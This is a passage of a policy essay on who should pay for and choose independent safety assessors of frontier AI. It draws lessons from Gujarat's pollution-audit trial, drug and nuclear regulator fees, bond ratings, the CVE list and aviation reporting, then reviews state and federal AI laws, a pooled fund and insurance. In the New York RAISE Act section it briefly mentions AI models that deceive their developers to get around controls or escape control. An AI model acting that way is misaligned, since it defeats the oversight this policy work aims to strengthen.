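Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees ($480), well below the cost of taking all the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking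 them all.

The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the plant | At random |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | About $480 on average | About $900, fixed in advance |
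| Re-checks of auditors' readings | None that auditors knew about | A random 20% |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year only |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

Staff from engineering colleges carried out the re-checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

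Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but re-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but suspiciously many readings were still just under the limit.

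In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

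The regulator's use of penalties explains this pattern. It seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it ordered or threatened such measures in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour only where they were likely to bring a serious penalty. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

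### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together, and later the accuracy bonus. The trial therefore measures the effect of the whole package and does not show that central payment alone makes auditors tell the truth.

The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors can win business by being lenient. If the fee rises but nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep the extra money and invent the results, or pass some of it back to the plant. Re-checks alone give auditors only a weak reason to be honest if they need the plant to rehire them. Even if someone could measure a separate effect for each part, adding the effects up might therefore make little sense.

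Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in their own right. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, but there was no such rise at plants under the old system. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised that someone might check those reports too. There is no similar evidence about central payment.

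Researchers would need to test all eight combinations of assignment, payment and re-checks to separate their effects. With 473 plants, each group would have about 59, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

The trial is even less informative about who should fund the pool, because the researchers funded it with money they had raised for the study. It did not test a compulsory charge on the plants, and it can't show whether plants that paid into a pool would lobby for low fees or infrequent checks.

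### Auditors hired by investors

A laboratory study comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor in experimental markets. When investors rather than managers had this power, a significantly smaller proportion of auditors' decisions violated their independence. The markets also appeared to produce more total value as a result.

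This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters even without Gujarat's re-checks and accuracy bonus. Investors in the experiment wanted accurate reports because they would lose money by relying on false ones. An AI developer's shareholders have less reason to want accurate reports of a danger that would mostly harm strangers, and some might prefer not to find it before a share sale. For public risks, the closest equivalent would be having a public body, or another group representing the people at risk, choose the assessor.

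### From 473 factories to a few developers

AI assessors depend on developers for access, even if they take no payment, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants to rehire them. Choosing at random among qualified assessors would stop developers from picking their own, but it would be less effective than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model, each will expect to assess the same developer again, and its staff may hope to work there.

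Frequent changes of assessor would also be wasteful, since each new team has to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need to know a client well. They also note that reputation may keep auditors more honest in a market with few firms, but that in the United States reputation has not been enough without oversight.

A bigger difference is that the re-checkers in Gujarat could take another sample from the same pipe and compare it with a legal limit. Many AI evaluations have no agreed limit, and two competent teams can get different results because they prompted the model differently or gave it different tools. An accuracy bonus would be risky in such cases, since it might reward assessors for agreeing with the re-checker rather than for finding something new. For well-specified tests, such as whether a model can break into a particular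 simulated network, a second team could repeat a random fifth of the work fairly cheaply. Such re-checking looks like the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy, provided the second team gets the same access to the model.

Better assessments would also need to have consequences. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was ready to cut off their electricity. If no authority can delay or restrict a dangerous model, an honest report may change little beyond the developer's reputation.

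Repeating the trial with AI companies would be difficult because there are so few of them. If researchers picked two of five developers at random for a new system, those two would have the most accurate reports one time in ten by chance alone. A better trial would randomise individual tests. For instance, researchers could randomly assign several dozen evaluations over a year either to an assessor the developer chose or to one chosen by lot, then have a second team repeat a sample of both kinds. The trial would need the developers' consent or a law requiring them to take part.

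## Funding records from other industries

The Gujarat trial ran for two years and changed several rules at once. Other industries have paid for inspections, ratings and incident records for decades, long enough to show which arrangements last and who comes to influence them. These histories are weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody knows what would have happened under a different payer. How far they apply to frontier AI depends on four conditions.

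| Field | Firms | Agreed standard | Permission an authority can withhold | Earlier disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Hundreds of companies | Clinical trials of safety and effectiveness | Approval to sell a drug | A poisonous medicine in 1937, thalidomide around 1960 |
| Nuclear power | Operators of 95 US reactors | Detailed engineering and operating rules | A licence to run a reactor | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
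| Bond ratings | Thousands of borrowers, a few rating agencies | Repayment in full and on time | None | The Penn Central railway's bankruptcy, 1970 |
| Software flaws | Thousands of software makers | A common numbering system | None | Many large hacks |
| Aviation | Many airlines and a very large number of pilots | Flight rules | A pilot's or airline's certificate | Many crashes |
| Frontier AI | A handful of developers | Few agreed limits | No general licence to release a model | Serious incidents, but no catastrophe |

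### Drug-review fees

Since 1992, American law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies for reviewing their products. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* shows that fees covered $1.36 billion of the review programme's $1.76 billion cost that year, or 77 percent, and taxpayers paid the rest.

The law sets a target for total fees by adjusting the previous year's amount for inflation, workload and agreed new staff. Yearly charges on approved products, about $404,000 each in 2025, supply 80 percent of the target, and application fees supply the rest. An application that includes clinical data will cost $4.6 million in fiscal 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Many applicants are exempt, mainly those with drugs for rare diseases and small companies submitting their first drug. In 2025, exemptions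 covered 43 percent of applications, weighted by the fee each would otherwise have owed.

The FDA pools companies' fees, so no company directly pays the team that reviews its drug. Companies also owe the application fee when they submit, before anyone knows the result. In both ways, the scheme is more like Gujarat's central pool than Gujarat's old system.

Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may spend them only if it spends at least as much taxpayers' money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025. The FDA spent $399 million of public money that year, so it could have cut this spending by 28 percent without breaking the rule. Companies paid $329 million in fees in the scheme's first five years and $5.3 billion in the five years to 2022. The rule has kept public money in the programme, but fees have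 paid for most of its growth.

In 2002, Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay before Americans got new medicines. BIO is not a neutral source, since its members pay the fees and benefit from quick approvals, but the auditors' figures do show that approvals became faster. Because the fees came with deadlines, the figures cannot separate the effect of the extra money from the effect of the deadlines.

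The dispute over safety also centres on the deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed their data. The auditors had found only a small rise in safety withdrawals, from 3.1 percent of new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5 percent in the eight years after, and the size of the rise depended on which years they compared. The evidence of harm from rushing to meet deadlines is stronger than the evidence that fees made the FDA lenient in general.

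Drug companies have a more direct way to influence the FDA than pressing for a particular approval, because the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* explains that the agency commits to these goals in return for fees, and that Congress has to renew the scheme every five years. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. Without a renewal, the agency would lose most of its drug-review budget, so its own income is at stake when it negotiates with the companies it regulates.

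Drug companies had the most reason to pay for quick reviews, and at first the FDA could not legally spend their fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress relaxed that restriction in 2002 and removed most of what was left in 2007. Fees now help pay for Sentinel, a system for detecting harm from approved drugs. A charge on AI developers could be similarly skewed toward pre-release tests, with little money for incident tracking or horizon scanning.

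Fees have given the FDA a steady income but have not protected it from political decisions. ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA posts, nearly 20 percent of the workforce. Drug review seems to have fared better than the rest of the agency. Staff time spent on it rose by 3 percent in fiscal 2025, although the inspection office's share of that time fell by 18 percent. The cuts came partway through the year, so these figures capture only some of their effect. The FDA's unspent fees from companies grew by $117 million to $414 million, and its main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle extra work.

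The biggest difference from frontier AI is the FDA's power to refuse approval. A drug company can't sell its product until the agency approves it, so it gains from paying for more reviewers. An AI developer that can release a model without approval would gain no time by paying for a review. The FDA also has decades of experience with clinical trials, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what many test results mean.

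### Nuclear fees and industry self-inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from activities that Congress or the commission excludes. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets out a budget of $971.5 million, of which fees will cover $818.8 million, or 84 percent. Taxpayers cover most of the remainder, which includes homeland security work, support for state regulators and fee exemptions for universities.

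The NRC first bills companies for work done specifically for them, such as reviewing a licence application, at $337 an hour. That brings in about $188 million. It then divides the remaining costs among classes of licence holder and splits each class's share among its members. The 95 operating reactors pay $5.55 million each, plus $325,000 for work on spent fuel and closed reactors.

Dividing a fixed cost equally is simple, but each payer's charge rises whenever another leaves. If one of the 95 reactors closed and the total stayed the same, the others would each pay about 1 percent more. Congress has capped the annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation, now $6.54 million. With the total unchanged, the fee would first exceed that cap at the 15th closure. If five AI developers paid equal shares and one left, the others' bills would rise by 25 percent, so a threat to leave would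 carry far more weight than it does among reactors.

The NRC's fees haven't insulated it from politics either. It expected to lose about 121 full-time posts from its direct regulatory work in fiscal 2026, or 7 percent, mainly through a government resignation programme. Its hourly rate went up, partly because overheads are now spread across fewer people. A 2025 executive order also required fixed caps on what the NRC charges for its reviews, to enforce deadlines. The caps give applicants predictable bills and the NRC a reason to be efficient. But if a review uncovers an unexpected problem, the NRC may have to spend many hours on it that the applicant doesn't pay for, which gives it less incentive to find problems.

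Reactor operators also pay for a second set of inspections that no law requires them to fund. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which its members support through dues. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, regularly inspect and grade each plant. The operators see the results, which are not public.

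The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, fairly describes the operators' position. An accident at one plant could turn voters and regulators against every plant, including the well-run ones. American law also makes all reactor operators contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance.

This gives companies a reason to inspect one another. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an accident anywhere would cost each of 20 operators $500 million, and that a $2 million inspection of one badly run plant would cut the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point. The inspection is worth $500,000 to each operator, so none of them would pay for it alone. If all 20 split the bill, each pays $100,000 for that $500,000 benefit.

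An operator would do even better by leaving the other 19 to pay, so shared danger is not enough to sustain the arrangement. INPO has also had help from insurers, who consider its grades when they set premiums. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', which embarrasses those at the bottom, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores INPO's warnings.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much that last threat matters. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing report to the company, whose top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure worked much better once the government had stepped in.

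Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers may depend on each other's safety, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. There are few enough of them to inspect one another. But many of the utilities that founded INPO were regional monopolies, so they could share a safety method with a utility in another state without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. They also haven't had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and some of them operate in countries whose companies would be unlikely to admit American inspectors. An AI version of INPO would lack the NRC's power to shut down a member, and the least careful developer could decline to join.

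### Bond ratings

A bond rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, the main American rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging issuers, the companies and public bodies that borrow by selling bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying, which was undermining the old business. Agencies and issuers now negotiate fees privately, usually with larger fees for larger bonds, so there is no public budget comparable with the FDA's.

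Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970, but Standard and Poor's (S&P) waited until July 1974. For four years, two similar agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different people. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied the effect of the payer by comparing the agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. If the economy improved or a borrower's finances weakened, both agencies should have responded, so a change in the difference between their ratings more likely came from something that changed at only one agency.

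Before S&P began charging bond issuers in July 1974, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's on the same bonds. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, this lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

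The study does not directly show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh before the switch. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the new arrangement created a stronger conflict of interest, either because the issuer was likely to pay a large fee or because its credit was weak and it had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had only been correcting for general harshness, ratings should have risen more widely. This is good evidence that who pays can affect a judgement even when nobody falsifies a measurement.

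Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that people rating companies for investors tended to give ratings that suited the client's existing position. The same evidence suggests the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better at spotting it.

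The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the present issuer-pays system, concluding that it gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. That shows the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could have done so while rating nearly all of them too generously, which is what investors complained about.

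The issuer-pays model closely resembles developer-pays evaluation, in which an AI company chooses and pays its assessor. The pressure on an AI assessor could be worse, because a rating agency has thousands of clients and can lose one with little harm, whereas an assessor with three frontier developers as clients might lose a third of its income. Investors can also eventually compare ratings with defaults, which happen every year. But if an assessor wrongly judges that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, there may be no ordinary failures to reveal the mistake before a disastrous one.

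### The public list of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each reported software flaw its own number, so that a software maker, a security company and a hospital know they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of organisations, including many software makers, assign the numbers. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the central programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Users worldwide rely on the list without paying for it.

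On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. The existing list would stay online, but nobody would add new flaws to it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) put the contract at about $40 million for the previous year and reported that the programme's funding had previously been in doubt until the last minute. CISA exercised an option that night to extend the contract for 11 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

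A public good used around the world came within a day of stopping because one agency had not renewed one contract. The cost was small for the American government and would have been trivial if the software industry had shared it. Each user could reasonably assume that someone else would pay, and for 25 years that assumption was correct.

The programme's funding has since become more secure but less transparent. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member, understands that the programme no longer has to compete for leftover money in CISA's budget. Neither side has disclosed the amount, and MITRE has refused to show the contract to a board member who repeatedly asked for it.

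*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan in Congress to give the programme a firmer legal basis through the 2027 defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law can protect a programme's existence more easily than its income, because Congress still has to appropriate the money.

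Several board members set up a CVE Foundation to find alternatives to a single government sponsor, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency launched its own system for identifying flaws. A second system is a useful backup, but the list is valuable mainly because everyone uses the same numbers. If half the world switched to a European system, defenders would have to work out which two entries described the same flaw.

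An AI incident database would face much the same funding problem, with many users and no obvious customer. The $40 million contract gives a rough idea of what a mature system can cost, though it also covers related programmes. That sum is four times the ceiling Congress set for all of CAISI's work in fiscal 2026. A new AI database would have far fewer reports to process and could start much smaller.

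AI incident reports would be harder to standardise than reports of software flaws. An engineer can usually reproduce a software flaw and list the affected versions. An AI agent may misbehave once in a thousand attempts, for reasons its developer can't explain, and the developer may change the model before anyone else can check. Software makers also have a commercial reason to take part in CVE, because their customers use the numbers to find out which updates they need. AI developers' customers do not yet depend on incident numbers this way.

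### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots, so only United benefited from the lesson.

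The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by paying for a national reporting system, which opened in 1976. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run the system because it recognised that people would not trust one run by the body that could punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near-misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. With some exceptions, such as accidents and crimes, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

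A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if they meet certain other conditions. This solves part of the free-rider problem, because only pilots who contribute to the public record get this private benefit.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now gives figures of more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. The growth shows that people are willing to use the system, but not that flying has become more dangerous or that the reports have made it safer. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise may mean only that more people have got into the habit of reporting.

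Separating the payer from the operator seems well worth copying for AI, and it needs no new technology. The system has kept its reporters' trust for half a century even though its funder is also their regulator. Confidentiality would be harder to achieve for AI. A report about a runway mix-up could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a report about strange behaviour in an unreleased frontier model might immediately identify the company, and perhaps the team. The FAA's promise is also valuable to pilots because they fear losing their licences, whereas AI researchers have no licence and, if they report a near-miss, have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator.

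## Laws and proposals that would make AI developers pay

Drug and nuclear companies pay their regulators' fees because they need permission to sell or operate. New York will do something similar with AI from 1 January 2027, when its RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to pay the running costs of the state office that oversees them. Most other AI laws and bills instead require a developer to carry out or buy an assessment at its own expense.

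### New York's charge

Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have registered and paid their share of the office's costs. A developer counts as large only if it meets the $500 million revenue threshold, so a laboratory that spends billions on training but sells little owes nothing. Universities in the state are exempt for their academic research, as is Empire AI, a state research consortium.

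A developer could not avoid paying just by moving its offices to Texas, because the act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York. The developer would also have to give up its New York customers.

The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, may recover the cost of administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". The office has to register developers, run a channel for reports of "critical safety incidents", and review the reports developers send. It also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models developers use internally. From 2028, it must give the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents.

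The charge therefore pays for a form of incident tracking, the activity that hardly appears in the grant lists. But the office will hear about few near-misses. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, and so does a loss of control. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. (The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.)

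Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office may share them with other government bodies. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would make the reports a club good for state governments and save each state the cost of building its own system.

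The act does not require the office to test models, make forecasts or give grants. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that the state is setting up a separate centre at Binghamton University to test powerful systems. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the centre has $55 million in backing. Running this centre is not one of the act's obligations, so the charge does not appear to cover it.

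The charge could pay for a little horizon scanning, because the office's yearly report may include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and gathering that information takes work. A developer might object that it was paying for research instead of administration, but the wording gives the office a reasonable case.

The office is small so far. It hired its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Registration opened in November. That month the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The act does not settle whether developers must pay for that unit too.

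The penalties for avoiding the charge are light. A developer that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus an amount equal to the unpaid charge. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but these penalties are for other offences, such as failing to report an incident. A large developer will probably pay the charge anyway, since an open dispute with New York's financial regulator would cost more.

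The usual worry about such charges is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies that fund it. New York's act avoids one cause of capture by having no expiry date, so the office will not have to negotiate its income with the industry every few years, as the FDA does. The office is more exposed to capture in its daily work, because a developer can ask it to accept internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, and because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

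The act requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify what they should be proportional to. The office can make rules, and could use them to base the shares on revenue or computing power, or to make them equal.

### Audits that developers have to buy

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. A large developer has to publish how it looks for catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, summarise what it found. It also has to disclose the extent to which outside assessors took part, but neither state makes it hire any. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, according to a comparison on the legal site Mondaq.

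New York nearly went further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a requirement that developers hire an independent third party for a yearly audit. The requirement was dropped in March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. In November, a proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" revived the idea with state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

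Illinois has passed the independent audit requirement that New York dropped. Its SB 315 takes effect in 2027 and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a requirement, the developer normally hires and pays the auditor.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that sign the code agree to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on sale. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code is complying with the law. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

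The code excuses a signatory that cannot find a qualified assessor. This is reasonable while assessors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies. But the exception gives developers a small reason not to help fix the shortage, since training more assessors would cost them money and remove their excuse.

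The most detailed mandate is in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July. It has two levels, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework.
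- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were good enough, with a report at least every six months.

Because the bill counts spending, it would cover companies that New York's revenue test misses, such as a laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million.

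| Law or bill | Status | Outside assessment | Who chooses and pays the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used one | The developer |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used one | The developer |
| SB 315, Illinois | In force from 2027 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Probably the developer |
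| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Independent evaluation, if the signatory can find an assessor | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, United States | Bill of July 2026 | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The developer |

All five let the developer pick its assessor, much like the old system in Gujarat that produced so many false reports. The FRONTIER Act adds some protections that Gujarat lacked. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The government could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, which resembles the trial's re-checks. Developers could not make an auditor's fee depend on the result, although auditors would still hope for repeat business.

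A verifier could lose its licence if the precautions it had approved proved inadequate. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This rule would reward candour, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

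The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly risk assessing a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the shield would also cover merely careless verifiers, so the threat of losing their licences would have to be their main incentive to be careful.

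Under the bill, honest reports would have consequences, as they did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model, and disobeying the suspension could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

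The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, and their independence from the AI industry, and to recommend remedies. The reports could show whether a few verifiers depended on a few clients for their income. But the bill would not give the government a way to pay verifiers itself if the reports found problems.

Taxpayers would still fund most of the oversight under the bill, because it would charge developers only for keeping the register. The government would need other money to license verifiers and read incident reports, whereas New York's charge covers all of the equivalent work. The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill passed, developers would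 pay more for audits, but New York's charge would have little left to fund.

The state laws also face a threat in court. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the New York and California laws possible "prime targets". A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. Companies that operate nationwide can fairly complain about duplicate audits, but a national system would save them money only if it replaced the state systems with something at least as useful.

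Mandates can also divert effort from open-ended work. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on three dangers: help with weapons, serious crimes that an AI system commits without human supervision, and AI systems that escape control. Suppose a developer has 20 people studying risks, four of whom look for dangers nobody has yet defined, and a new audit requires six people's time. If the company hires nobody, those four are the easiest to reassign, because no auditor will ask for their results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and change an audit's scope as new issues emerge. This would help, provided the developer's contract covered the cost of the extra time.

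### A fund that hires the assessors

Under a pooled fund, developers would still pay for assessments but would no longer choose the assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading companies contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, decide which assessors are qualified, and select, pay and rotate them. It would also give them a protected way to report interference.

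The proposal is modeled on the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Such associations now certify products from cars to medical devices. Boiler owners had a stronger private reason to join than AI developers do, because their own boilers were the ones most likely to kill their workers.

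When Koivula and Tlaie made the proposal, the largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is about what a large American company pays its financial auditors. The same rate would raise about $350 million from the nearly $700 billion that Axios expected the largest data-centre companies to invest in 2026. That is about 35 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023.

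Capital spending is a convenient basis for the charge because it grows with the industry, but the company doing the spending is not always the developer. A developer that rents computers instead of building its own data centres records most of the cost as an operating expense. It might pay almost nothing, and its cloud provider could pay for assessments of the developer's models. Charging for all computing power, whether owned or rented, would avoid this problem. The fund's income would also fall in a downturn, as donations from AI shareholders would, but a reserve built up in good years could offset the fall.

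The bigger weakness is that contributions would be voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. But several large developers do not belong to the Forum, and its members could still free-ride. If a law made contributions compulsory, they would become a levy, a charge on the industry for a stated purpose.

Even a compulsory fund would need rules to protect it from the influence of the developers who pay into it. The nonprofit would take advice from industry and civil society, and developers could use their advisory role to argue for tests their models pass. If the fund picked every assessor, the whole field could also miss risks that the fund overlooked. The fund could limit both problems by reserving part of its budget for tests that no developer had requested.

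Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of audits. But there is so little evidence that they do not recommend any particular way of paying for audits, even though several of them work for organisations that audit AI systems and would gain from more funding.

### What insurance can pay for

In principle, insurance would make developers pay according to the risk they create. An insurer can charge careless clients more, require precautions as a condition of coverage, inspect clients, or fund safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether this would work for frontier AI. Its author works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

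Insurers have said they might cover an AI developer for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic losses, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at the usual rates for cyber insurance.

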